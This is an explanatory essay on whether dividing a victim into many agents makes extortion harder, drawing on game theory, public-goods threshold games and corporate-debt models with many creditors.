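# Whether splitting into many agents makes extortion harder, and the free-rider problem in threats against many parties

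## Threats, extortion and what it means to split the victim

In extortion, a threatener says it will harm a victim unless the victim hands over money or something else of value. The harm would leave the victim worse off than if the threatener had never made a demand. The threatened party is called the victim whether or not it pays.

The simplest models of extortion have one threatener and one victim, but a gang may threaten a street of shopkeepers, and a hacker may threaten a thousand companies. Tobias Baumann, who writes on s-risks (risks of suffering on a very large scale), suggested in a short passage of *Factors of extortion scenarios* that an agent might make itself harder to extort by splitting into many subagents. He added that he was not confident of this. His reasoning builds on a few ideas about threats between two parties.

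### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Baumann distinguishes extortion from trade using a "default option", roughly what each party would have done if it had simply pursued its own interests. In trade, both parties change what they do and end up better off than under the default. In extortion, one party demands resources and threatens to make the other worse off than under the default if it doesn't get them. Carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too, or at least brings it no benefit. Retaliation also makes both sides worse off, but it comes only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, similarly describe a threat as a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in carrying out.

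Payoffs alone cannot distinguish extortion from trade. Once a threat has been made, payment leaves both sides better off than carrying out the threat would, just as a sale leaves buyer and seller better off than no sale. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong therefore compares each outcome with the default. The threatener likes surrender best, the victim likes it less than the default, and carrying out the threat is a loss for the threatener. All of that can also be true of hard bargaining. For Armstrong, it is extortion if a victim who resists and suffers the threatened act ends up worse off than in the default. By contrast, a customer who leaves empty-handed because a shopkeeper will not lower his price is no worse off than before entering the shop.

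The word "blackmail" once covered both selling protection and extortion. Hardin, in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, traces one early use to the tribute that English people near the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. A chieftain was selling a service if he kept other raiders away, but he was extorting if he took payment to call off his own raids.

People often disagree about what the default is. Armstrong notes that in the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that any country may station missiles with its allies, as the United States had done in Turkey. Philosophers have the same trouble with coercion in general. Robert Nozick's influential 1969 essay measured threats against the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's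 *Coercion* points out, can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick let the slave's preference between the two baselines decide which one applies, whereas Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book, asked whether the proposal would leave its recipient worse off than he ought to be.

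Baumann concedes that the boundaries of his definitions are unclear. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion of an egoist who would by default walk past, yet most people gain from such a law. He suspects people condemn extortion and accept retaliation mainly for practical reasons, since extortion harms most agents while the possibility of retaliation helps keep them cooperative. His main example avoids the dispute over definitions because its default is clear.

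### Alice, Bob and three ratios

Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and each values money in proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that destroys everything Bob owns, and pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat, or makes one and drops it | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
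| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann defines three ratios on outcomes like these. One is the threatener's possible gain divided by her possible loss, which here is 1,000/500, or 2. When this ratio is high, the threat should be attractive to make. If Alice has to press the button whenever Bob refuses, she comes out ahead on average if the chance that he pays is above one in three. If the button cost her $5,000, the ratio would be 0.2, and the chance that he pays would have to be above five in six.

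Bob's decision depends on the cost of paying divided by what paying saves him, which is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11. A low ratio predicts that the victim will pay. Bob does better to pay if he thinks the chance of Alice pressing the button is above one in ten. A demand for $10 would lower the ratio to 0.001. A demand for $9,000 would raise it to 9, leaving Bob little to gain by giving in.

The remaining ratio is the harm to the victim divided by the cost to the threatener, which here is 10,000/500, or 20. It affects whether Bob should believe Alice's threat. If pressing the button cost Alice $10,000 instead of $500, the ratio would be 1, and Bob could reasonably doubt that she would press it.

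Baumann expects extortion to work well only when the gain-to-loss ratio is above 1, the victim's ratio is below 1 and the harm-to-cost ratio is above 1. He offers this as a heuristic without deriving it, but it can be used to measure a defence. Suppose Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat now costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. The gain-to-loss ratio drops from 2 to 0.4 and the harm-to-cost ratio from 20 to 4.4, so by Baumann's rule the extortion fails.

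The table leaves out reputation. If a payment tempts other people to threaten Bob, or tempts Alice to come back, giving in costs him more than $1,000, possibly much more.

### Credible threats, and victims who never pay

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, which makes her threat less credible. A threat is credible when the victim has reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, held that threats generally have this inherent implausibility. He described four remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear irrational.

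*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) distinguishes players who only act in turn from players who can commit to a rule beforehand. If Alice and Bob only act in turn, Bob can ignore her threat, because she will not want to press the button when the time comes. If Alice can first commit to pressing it if and only if he refuses, Bob has to choose between $9,000 and nothing. Bob can also try to commit first. If he commits to refusing before she commits to anything, and she knows it, making a threat can only cost her money. According to *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017), Reinhard Selten's 1976 model of kidnapping simply assumes that the threat to kill the hostage has some credibility, even though the killing cannot improve the kidnapper's position.

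What a victim does also depends on how it makes decisions. A causal agent picks the act with the best effects from now on. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, which *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the web forum LessWrong, describes as acting as if one had already made every commitment one would have liked to make. A causal Bob pays when the threat is credible, so a threatener who can predict this has an incentive to threaten him. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a blackmailer who predicts her victims perfectly. She can start a computer program that will publish a secret, costing her and the victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim wires her $1,000. She starts it only if she foresees payment, so she blackmails causal agents but not agents that would refuse. Under the theory that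 Yudkowsky and Soares defend, a close relative of the updateless one, the victim should refuse even after the blackmail has begun, provided that the blackmailer seldom errs. If she wrongly targets a refuser nine times in 10,000, a policy of refusal costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 payment.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls such recommendations insane. He argues that once the letter has arrived, not being blackmailed is no longer an option, and someone who can escape ruin for $1 should pay. He adds that a vengeful agent who follows causal decision theory, and would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit, also escapes most blackmail. Schwarz and those he criticises agree that a victim with a reputation for refusing will face fewer threats, but they disagree about whether it is rational to refuse after the threat has come.

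Threateners can reason in the same way. An updateless Alice may press the button after a refusal, even at a loss, because a policy of always doing so is profitable if refusals are rare. Baumann finds no obvious solution even if each can read the other's source code, since Bob might resolve never to pay and Alice might equally resolve to press regardless.

### From one Bob to ten

In a variant of this example, the $10,000 belongs to ten people with $1,000 each, and Alice's button destroys all of it. Baumann thinks that whether the ten would be easier or harder to extort than Bob probably depends on details such as whether they still coordinate to punish extortionists. If they do not, he thinks splitting is probably a mistake, because Alice could threaten them separately "with impunity". He suggests that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, might be an example. If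 they coordinate perfectly, an individual member may be difficult to extort. Alice would have less to gain than she had from Bob, since each member owns less, and just as much to lose if the others retaliate.

Alice might also try to extort all ten at once. Baumann thinks this would be difficult, because some may give in while others refuse. Each has an incentive to "freeride" by refusing, in the hope that the others give in and Alice does not carry out the threat. Each also risks giving in and suffering the harm anyway because others refused. Both considerations might make giving in less attractive and extortion less feasible.

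So Bob might benefit from splitting into subagents "that interact in the right ways". Baumann adds that this may not work at all, or that the reverse, "joining up", may be more promising. Individual humans cannot physically split, but collectives of agents with similar values might be able to, and so might advanced AI systems. He compares this to a political conflict in which one side may or may not benefit from having both radicals and moderates. In *Research priorities for preventing threats* he lists the effect of large populations of threateners and victims as an open question.

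His passage covers two kinds of demand that need separate treatment. A joint demand is one threat against the whole group, which the threatener carries out or drops for everyone depending on how many pay. Alice can make a joint demand with a single button. For example, she could ask each person for $100 and press it unless at least eight of them pay. Separate demands are threats to each member, which the threatener carries out or drops according to what that member does, so Alice needs ten buttons to make them.

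With ten buttons, dividing the money need not change anything. Suppose each button costs Alice $50 to press and she asks each person for $100. Her gain-to-loss ratio is 100/50, or 2, the victim's ratio is 100/900, or about 0.11, and the harm-to-cost ratio is 1,000/50, or 20, all the same as before. The smaller prize protects the ten only if the cost of an attack doesn't shrink with it. At $500 per button, Alice's gain-to-loss ratio would fall to 0.2. Any other effect of splitting has to come from how the ten influence one another, or from what the rest learn from Alice's treatment of one.

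Under a joint demand, each member can free-ride by refusing to pay and hoping that enough others will pay to satisfy the threatener. A member who pays $100 may still lose the remaining $900 because too few others paid. Free-riding hurts Alice, though how much depends on the number of payments she requires. It helps the ten members only if she foresees the shortfall and never makes the demand. Once she has made a threat that she will really carry out, they all lose everything if the payments fall short.

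Separate demands tempt each member to free-ride by paying and relying on others to make extortion unprofitable. A member who refuses may lose $1,000, while the benefit goes largely to the other nine, because a threatener who collects little and keeps paying to press buttons has reason to stop. Each member would therefore rather pay $100 and let someone else refuse, which helps Alice. Baumann makes the same point about defences against extortion in general, which he likens to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, where everyone prefers that others do the work. A single Bob has no one else to rely on, and if his payment invites more threats, he bears all the consequences, whereas a member of the ten who pays may bear only a tenth of them.

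Having many victims can also make a threat more credible. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) analyses an attacker who gains control of validators, the computers that confirm transactions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, and threatens their owners with financial penalties. Punishing one owner who refuses may be worth it to the attacker because it keeps the threat credible to the others. Alice has the same reason to press the button when the first of ten victims refuses, but not when her only victim is a Bob she will never meet again. If she lacks the means to punish everyone, she can still announce a priority list, the order in which she will punish those who refuse.

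How far the ten give in to these temptations depends partly on how they reason. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who can each spend $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do so. Causal agents vote only if they already expect the other nine to vote. Agents who see that the others reason the same way will all vote, even without altruism. Ten subagents copied from one Bob might refuse to pay for the same reason. But being copied from the same person may not be enough, because updateless agents who start from different beliefs may adopt very different policies and fail to coordinate, according to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*.

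Splitting may make extortion harder because a threatener who makes one demand on everybody cannot count on the money, since each victim hopes that others will pay and fears paying in vain. But the threatener can instead approach the members one at a time, and each will find it cheaper to pay than to resist for the benefit of the rest. Joining up may protect the members better, because a single decision-maker bears the whole loss from giving in and can refuse or retaliate with everything the group owns.

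## Why splitting could protect when one demand is made on everyone

Baumann gives free-riding and the fear of paying in vain as two reasons why ten people might resist a joint demand better than one rich Bob. Both are familiar from research on public goods, which are benefits that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they contributed. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) note in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* that selfish players can free-ride on an effort that succeeds, and that those who contribute to one that fails are "suckered". Under a joint demand, the public good is Alice not pressing the button, and the contributions are the payments to her. The case for splitting is that groups that struggle to fund public goods should also struggle to pay extortionists.

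Suppose Alice asks each of the ten for $100 and will certainly press the button if too few pay. Pressing it costs each of them $1,000 on top of anything they have already paid, which she doesn't refund. The ten decide at the same time, and each cares only about their own money. People have reason to fear paying in vain only because the $1,000 loss is added to the payment. If the button instead wiped out whatever each person had left of an original $1,000, someone who paid in vain would lose $100 to Alice and $900 to the button, the same total as someone who refused.

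### When all ten must pay

If Alice insists on ten payments, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal triggers the button. A victim is pivotal if the other nine pay, and otherwise makes no difference. Refusing costs $1,000 for certain. Paying costs $100 if the other nine pay and $1,100 if any of them refuses. So paying is the better choice when

1,000 × (chance that all nine others pay) > 100,

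which means that the chance must exceed 0.1. That may sound easy to satisfy. But if each of the others pays independently with probability *p*, the chance that all nine pay is *p*⁹, and this exceeds 0.1 only if *p* is above about 0.77. If Alice asks for $500 each, *p* has to be above about 0.93. A single Bob who faces a demand for $1,000 against a loss of $10,000 has to judge whether Alice means it, but he needs no confidence in anyone else.

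The game has two obvious equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. In one, everyone pays, and anyone who stopped paying would lose $1,000 to save $100. In the other, everyone refuses, and anyone who paid would lose $100 for nothing. All ten prefer the outcome in which they all pay, but none of them can tell from that alone what the others will do.

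Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Refusing is like going after the hare, because its result does not depend on the others. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, showed that a little uncertainty about the payoffs can determine what the players choose. Their argument, applied to the ten victims, assumes that each has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payment's cost relative to the harm. A victim who thinks the payment costs more than the harm will refuse. One who thinks it costs slightly less will worry that at least one of the others has a higher estimate and will refuse, and so will refuse too. The same worry then spreads to victims with lower and lower estimates.

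It stops spreading at a definite cut-off. A victim whose estimate lies exactly there cannot tell how its estimate ranks among the ten, so it must treat every number of other payers from zero to nine as equally likely. The chance that all nine pay is therefore one in ten, and paying is worthwhile only if it costs less than a tenth of the harm. Morris and Shin (2000) call such evenly spread beliefs "Laplacian" in *Global Games* and use them as a shortcut for predicting bank runs and currency crises.

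The cut-off for ten victims is the $100 that Alice asks for. They would all pay $99 but refuse to pay $101. She could therefore collect just under $1,000 in total, whereas a lone Bob would pay almost $10,000 rather than lose everything. If a hundred people shared Bob's money, each would have $100 to lose and would pay at most $1, for a total of $100. On this theory, which is about the strongest case for splitting, the most Alice can collect is Bob's wealth divided by the number of people who share it.

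Van Damme and Carlsson compare their result with three other theories of how players choose between equilibria. All three give the same cut-off as theirs when there are only two players, but not with ten victims. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's "risk dominance" then gives about $176, while two theories by Werner Güth, one of them with a co-author, give $500 and about $2. Harsanyi and Selten also rank risk dominance below a rule that selects the equilibrium everyone prefers, and by that rule the ten would pay any amount under $1,000.

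The kind of uncertainty also matters. In the argument above, the victims are all estimating the same unknown fact, but Van Damme and Carlsson also consider players who each have an independent chance of preferring the safe option. If each of the ten has such a chance of refusing no matter what, the rest can still find it worthwhile to pay as long as that chance is below about 23 percent. Real people may also be less wary than the theories suggest. Bolle and Spiller (2021), in *Cooperation against all predictions*, tested four-player stag hunts in which three prominent theories favoured no cooperation, and players cooperated between 70.3 and 99.7 percent of the time.

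### When five payments are enough

Alice can make the ten less afraid of paying in vain by requiring fewer payments, but this gives them a reason to free-ride. Suppose five payments will satisfy her. A victim is now pivotal only if exactly four of the other nine pay. With three or fewer, one more payment is too little, and with five or more it is unnecessary. There are 126 ways to choose four people out of nine, so if each pays with probability *p*, the chance of being pivotal is

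126 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*)⁵.

Paying costs a victim $100 and saves $1,000 if that victim is pivotal. A victim is therefore indifferent between paying and refusing when the chance of being pivotal is 0.1, which happens when *p* is about 0.234 or 0.669.

The lower value is unstable. If people become slightly more willing to pay, each is more likely to be pivotal and has more reason to pay, so payment rises further. If they become slightly less willing, payment falls to zero, which is also an equilibrium because one person paying alone cannot reach the required five payments. The value around 0.669 is stable, because if people become slightly more willing to pay, each is less likely to be pivotal and some go back to refusing. Universal payment is not an equilibrium, since anyone could keep their $100 and rely on the other nine.

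The chance of being pivotal never rises above 0.26, whatever *p* is. So if Alice asked for more than about $260 each, ten people who all reasoned the same way would never pay, even though each would be risking $1,000.

There are also 252 equilibria in which exactly five people pay and the other five do not. None of the payers can stop without triggering the button, and none of the others has any reason to start. Once Alice has made the threat, this is the cheapest outcome for the group, at $500 in total. But everybody would rather be one of the five who pay nothing, and ten identical people who cannot talk have no way to decide which five those will be. Alice could solve this by naming five people who must pay.

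Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, first worked out the general theory of such games, in which a group receives a benefit if enough members make a fixed contribution. When one contribution is enough, the game is called the volunteer's dilemma. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, linked this game to the "diffusion of responsibility" among bystanders, each of whom leaves the helping to someone else.

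If Alice wanted only one payment of $500, from anybody, Bob would pay it to save his $10,000. Each of the ten would pay only if the chance that nobody else would was at least one half. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each has about a 7 percent chance of paying, and there is a 46 percent chance that nobody pays.

Diekmann mentions "superrationality" as a possible way out. Superrational players reason like the ten voters Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, and choose the probability of paying that would be best if everyone adopted it. In the volunteer's dilemma with a $100 payment, ten such players would each pay with a probability of about 0.40, compared with 0.23 for ordinary players, and the chance that nobody paid would drop from about 8 percent to under 1 percent. Diekmann also finds that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can communicate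 freely. Superrationality and free communication would both help the ten once Alice had made the threat, but they would also make it easier for her to collect.

The number of payments Alice requires determines which of the two problems is worse for her. The table shows the equilibria in which all ten victims behave alike, with a demand of $100. The second column shows how likely each victim must think the others are to pay before paying is worthwhile. The remaining columns describe the equilibrium with the most payment.

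| Payments required | Others must pay with probability above | Each pays with probability | Chance that Alice presses the button | Average amount Alice collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 8% | $226 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 7% | $669 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 3% | $933 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1 | 0% | $1,000 |

As Alice requires more payments, free-riding declines but the fear of paying in vain grows, so Baumann's two effects can't simply be added together. A threatener who is confident that the victims trust one another to pay should require nearly everyone to pay. Without that confidence, the threatener should require fewer payments and accept some free-riding.

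### Larger groups

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) proves a version of this for groups that need a fixed number of contributions, at least two. In the best equilibrium in which all members behave alike, both the chance of success and the average member's payoff fall as the group grows. When six contributions are needed and each costs a fifth of the benefit, members of groups larger than 22 contribute nothing. Alice's demand for five payments of $100 is small enough to avoid this, but her chance of getting them falls from 93 percent with ten victims towards 81 percent as the number of victims grows.

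Alice would probably want more payments from a larger group. If she always requires half of the members to pay a tenth of what they stand to lose, the equilibria in which members decide at random whether to pay no longer exist once the group has more than about 64 members. Palfrey and Rosenthal had observed that such equilibria "disappear" as groups grow. Members could still coordinate on which half pays, but without a leader this is harder in a larger group.

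Small accidents make extortion harder. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studied one party making offers to many others, such as a corporate raider bidding for a company's shares. The raider does best by making the bid conditional on every shareholder accepting, since this makes everyone pivotal. Segal considers this unrealistic for large groups. He showed that if each person has a small chance of failing to respond, perhaps because a letter is lost, and the expected number of lost replies keeps growing with the group, then its members stop being pivotal under any scheme as the group grows.

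Suppose one reply in twenty is lost. With 100 victims and 95 payments required, a victim who expects all the others to try to pay has an 18 percent chance of being pivotal, which justifies paying $100 to protect $1,000. With 1,000 victims and 950 payments required, the chance is below 6 percent, so refusing is better.

Not every model favours small groups. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026) found in *Group size as selection device* that people who are unsure how many others there are become more willing to join a venture when they expect the group to be large. But in their game someone who stays out gets nothing from the venture's success, whereas Alice's button spares everyone or no one, whether or not they paid. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models groups whose members have private information and which succeed only if some fraction of members take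 part. As the group grows, the chance of success tends to either one or zero, depending on how fast the required fraction shrinks. When the chance tends to zero, organised groups do substantially better than unorganised ones. For victims, success means raising the money for Alice, so a group that organises itself after receiving a threat may become easier to extort.

### Refunds and hidden thresholds

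Alice can remove the fear of paying in vain by returning the money if too few people pay. If all ten must pay, a victim who pays then loses $100 if the others also pay and $1,000 if they don't, while a refuser always loses $1,000. Paying is never worse than refusing, and if Alice adds a dollar to each refund, paying is better no matter what the others do. Segal notes that a party who needs unanimous agreement can do the same by promising to compensate those who accept if anyone rejects. Everyone then accepts, so the party never has to pay the compensation.

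In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) proposed this kind of contract as a way for entrepreneurs to fund public goods. An extortionist could use it to undo the benefit of splitting. Alice could ask each of the ten for $990 and collect $9,900, nearly as much as she could have taken from Bob.

Experiments on refunds have studied public goods, with mixed results. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refunds with a bonus work in the laboratory. *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) found that plain automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly, though nearly all groups reached the threshold anyway. Unlike an honest entrepreneur, Alice also has the problem that her victims must trust her to give the money back. She could avoid this by collecting pledges that become payments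 only when all ten victims have signed.

Refunds do much less to reduce free-riding. When five payments are enough, a victim with a guaranteed refund is indifferent between paying and refusing if the chance of being pivotal is a tenth of the chance that at least four others pay. The unstable solution at 0.234 disappears, but the other rises only from 0.669 to about 0.674. So refunds are most useful to Alice when she needs everyone to pay, or when the victims would otherwise all end up refusing.

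She might also keep the required number secret. McBride (2003) predicts that a small increase in uncertainty about the threshold raises participation when success is worth a lot to each member, and lowers it when success is worth little. As an extreme example of how uncertainty can help Alice, suppose she announces that she will draw the required number at random from one to ten after the payments have come in. However many others pay, each victim's payment has a one in ten chance of being decisive, and that chance is worth $100 to the victim. If she asks for $99, each victim does best by paying, regardless of what the others do. She collects $990 and never has to press the button, since ten payments satisfy any number she might draw. The victims don't have to trust her to give refunds, but they do have to believe that the draw will be fair.

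### If seven out of ten pay

Suppose Alice has demanded payment from all ten, and seven have paid, giving her $700. Pressing the button would cost her $500 and punish the seven along with the three who refused, leaving each of the seven $1,100 poorer.

Either choice could hurt her later. If she presses, the next group will learn that paying does not guarantee safety, and each member will want more assurance that the others will pay before paying anything. If she relents, the next group will learn that seven payments are enough when she asks for ten, and some of its members will free-ride. She never faces this choice with a lone Bob who must either pay in full or refuse.

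The ten may also foresee that Alice will be tempted to relent. In that case her real threshold is lower than the one she announces, and the reasoning about five payments applies here too. Each victim has to guess both how many others will pay and how many payments Alice will accept, and their guesses may differ. She can avoid some of this by asking from the start for a number of payments she expects to get, such as eight. But she is still worse off than with Bob, because she has to tolerate two free-riders.

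### Harder to extort but not always safer

All these difficulties reduce what Alice can expect to gain, but if she makes the threat anyway, they can lead to the harm everyone wanted to avoid.

When five payments are enough and each victim pays with a probability of 0.669, Alice collects $669 on average. After the cost of sometimes pressing the button, she keeps about $632, well below the $1,000 that Bob would have paid. By that measure, the ten are harder to extort. But they lose about $141 each, or $1,408 in total, while Bob would have lost $1,000. They lose more because in 7 percent of cases too few of them pay and the button destroys $10,000. Alice still profits, so she still has reason to threaten them.

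Stubborn or absent-minded members can make the gap much wider. Suppose Alice requires ten payments, and each victim has a 10 percent chance of refusing whatever the consequences. Each of the others still finds it worthwhile to pay, because there is about a 39 percent chance that the other nine will all pay. But all ten pay only 35 percent of the time, and Alice presses the button the other 65 percent. If she keeps whatever she has received, she makes about $574 on average, and each victim loses about $741. She would do better to require eight payments, which would bring her about $865 on average and reduce the chance of pressing the button to 7 percent. A threatener who misjudges how many victims will refuse may realise this too late.

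Baumann is interested in extortion mainly out of concern about threats that are carried out, since these could cause a great deal of suffering. A payment transfers money, whereas pressing the button destroys it. If Bob always pays, he loses money but never suffers the threatened harm, as long as Alice keeps her word. If the ten instead all decide to refuse, any threat she carries out costs them $10,000, ten times what Bob would have paid. Even counting only the money, they do better than Bob only if their refusal prevents more than nine out of ten of the threats he would have faced.

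## Models in which many lenders resist extortion better than one

Economists have studied borrowing from several lenders instead of one in more detail than any other kind of protective splitting. A company that could repay its debt may threaten to withhold the money unless its lenders accept less. The company is the threatener, and the lenders are the victims, who give in by forgiving part of the debt. In finance, "default" means failing to pay a debt and is unrelated to Baumann's default option.

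The models are well developed partly because companies choose how many lenders to have, and economists want to explain the choice. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, describes how the theory changed. Older models assumed that a company defaults only when its debts exceed the value of its assets, since lenders could otherwise enforce payment. Later models allowed for managers who can hide or divert cash. These models distinguish a liquidity default, when the company doesn't have the money, from a strategic default, when it has the money but refuses to pay in order to get better terms. Only strategic default resembles extortion, but lenders may not be able to prove which kind they face.

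### Two lenders and one manager

Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, asked how many lenders a company should borrow from. The manager can keep the company's cash and tell the lenders there is none. The lenders can respond by seizing the company's assets, but these are usually worth more in the manager's hands than at auction, so both sides can gain from a deal in which she keeps the assets and pays part of the debt. If she expects to settle for a small payment, she has a reason to default even in a good year.

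Suppose a manager named Carol has $100,000 in cash and owes $90,000. Her machines would sell for $40,000, but they are worth $120,000 to her because she can keep using them. If she defaults on a single lender, a deal that leaves her the machines is worth $80,000 more to the two of them than a sale. If they split this gain equally, the lender gets the $40,000 sale value plus $40,000 of the gain, so Carol settles a $90,000 debt for $80,000.

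Now suppose Carol borrowed from two lenders, each with a claim on half of the machines, and she needs both halves to stay in business. A deal requires all three people to agree. If they share the gain equally, Carol keeps only a third of it and the lenders together receive about $93,300, so she does better to pay the $90,000 she owes. The two lenders get more than the single lender did because each of them can block the deal, even if they are no tougher than he was. With ten such lenders, Carol's share of the gain would fall to one eleventh, provided she had enough cash to buy them all out.

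Real bargaining may not end in equal shares, but the protection doesn't depend on exactly equal shares. Bolton gives a simpler reason that dispersed debt discourages strategic default, which is the difficulty of gathering many people to negotiate. A manager who expects the talks to fail and the lenders to sell her machines also has a reason to pay.

The same difficulty hurts everyone when Carol really has no money. Suppose the machines would sell for $40,000 at auction. An outsider could run them and make them worth $100,000, a gain of $60,000, but would have to spend $25,000 examining the business before making an offer. With one lender, the outsider can expect half the gain, or $30,000, which covers the examination. With two lenders, he can expect only a third, or $20,000, so he stays away. The two lenders then get $40,000 at auction, while a single lender would have received $70,000.

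So two lenders collect $10,000 more than one in a good year and $30,000 less in a bad year. They collect more on average only if the chance of a bad year is below one in four. Bolton and Scharfstein likewise find that the best number of lenders depends on the company's credit rating, its technology and the market for its assets. A company likely to run out of cash may want debt that is easy to renegotiate, even though this leaves the lenders more exposed to bluffing.

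*The Design of Corporate Debt Structure and Bankruptcy* (von Thadden, Berglöf and Roland, 2009) starts from the idea that lenders can also gain from being able to collect separately. In its model, courts can seize a company's assets but not its cash, and the company makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to its creditors. A single creditor can threaten to take the assets, so the company can credibly promise to pay no more than they are worth. If there are two creditors and the company must deal with each separately, either can foreclose to collect its own debt, so the company may have to pay twice the value of its assets to keep them. In Carol's case, that would be $80,000 instead of $40,000.

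But larger debts also make it more tempting to default on both creditors at once. Their claims then exceed the company's assets, and bankruptcy law has to scale them down. The best contract balances the extra money the company can promise in good times against these defaults. Von Thadden and his co-authors observe in *The Design of Corporate Debt Structure and Bankruptcy* that the number of creditors wouldn't matter if the debtor could negotiate with all of them together without friction. They cite evidence that such negotiations usually involve substantial friction, which increases with the number of creditors.

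### A banker who threatens to stop collecting

A bank can face the same problem from its own banker. *A Theory of Bank Capital* (Diamond and Rajan, 1999) describes a banker who has learned how to get the most out of a particular borrower, because she knows how to find the best alternative use for his project if he refuses to pay. The people who financed her loan lack this skill and would recover nothing without her. She can therefore threaten to stop collecting unless they let her keep part of the money. Diamond and Rajan call this an attempt to "extort a rent", meaning income she gets only because nobody can replace her.

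In their example, the banker can collect 1.4 in a good state and 0.8 in a bad one. The two are equally likely, so she collects 1.1 on average. If she and the financiers split equally everything that depends on her skill, the financiers receive only 0.55 on average, so they will not lend her more than that.

She can raise more by taking deposits. Depositors may withdraw at any time, and the bank serves them in order of arrival until its money runs out. If the bank owes them 1.4, it can pay them in full in the good state. In the bad state, depositors know the bank can collect only 0.8, so they all rush to withdraw. Diamond and Rajan assume such a run destroys half of what the bank could collect, which leaves 0.4. Depositors get 0.9 on average.

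The banker can do slightly better by promising depositors only 0.8, which is safe in both states, and raising the rest as capital. The investors who provide capital own whatever is left after the depositors are paid, but they have no right to withdraw it. In the good state 0.6 is left, and the banker can still use her threat to take half of it.

| How the bank raises money | Outsiders receive in the good state | Outsiders receive in the bad state | Outsiders' average | Banker's average rent | Average loss from runs |
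|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that investors can renegotiate | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Deposits of 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Deposits of 0.8 plus capital | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0 |

Deposits of 1.4 eliminate the banker's rent, but at these odds the runs cost more than she would have taken under the mixed arrangement. If the chance of the bad state were below about 43 percent, the larger deposits would raise more money. Tolerating a little extortion can therefore be better than adopting a defence that also causes runs in hard times.

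In Diamond and Rajan's model, the rule of first come, first served protects depositors from extortion by the banker. Having many financiers is not enough by itself, because several investors who can act together give in just as one would.

Suppose a bank owes ten depositors $100 each, and the banker can collect the full $1,000 from the bank's loans. If she refuses to help, the loans would sell for only $500. She proposes that each depositor accept $60. If the depositors had to share the loans equally after a refusal, they would get $50 each, so all ten would be better off accepting.

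Under first come, first served, a depositor who expects the other nine to accept can withdraw the full $100. One who expects them all to run has an even chance of getting $100 by joining the line and would get nothing by waiting. Running is better in both cases, so no depositor accepts the offer. After the run, the depositors hold the loans and can bargain directly with the borrower, who no longer needs to deal with the banker. The banker's rent falls to zero, and because she can foresee this, she never makes the proposal.

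The depositors as a group would do at least as well by renegotiating as by running. The rule protects them by preventing them from acting on their common interest once the banker has made her threat. This may not be why banks take deposits, however. Bolton notes that fragile short-term debt may instead result from lenders protecting themselves at one another's expense, in which case it could be an inefficient outcome that nobody designed as a defence.

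### When collecting takes effort

Carol's lenders can block a deal just by withholding consent. If lenders instead have to hire lawyers, search for hidden assets and fight in court, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. *The Optimal Concentration of Creditors* (Bris and Welch, 2001) studies this situation and reaches the opposite conclusion about splitting.

In one model, a company in distress and its creditors fight over a fixed sum, and each side's share depends on how much it spends relative to the other. A creditor who spends another dollar bears the whole cost, but if there are ten equal creditors, it receives only a tenth of the resulting gain. The managers keep all of what their spending wins. If effort costs both sides the same, the managers spend as much as a single creditor, twice as much as two creditors combined, and ten times as much as ten combined.

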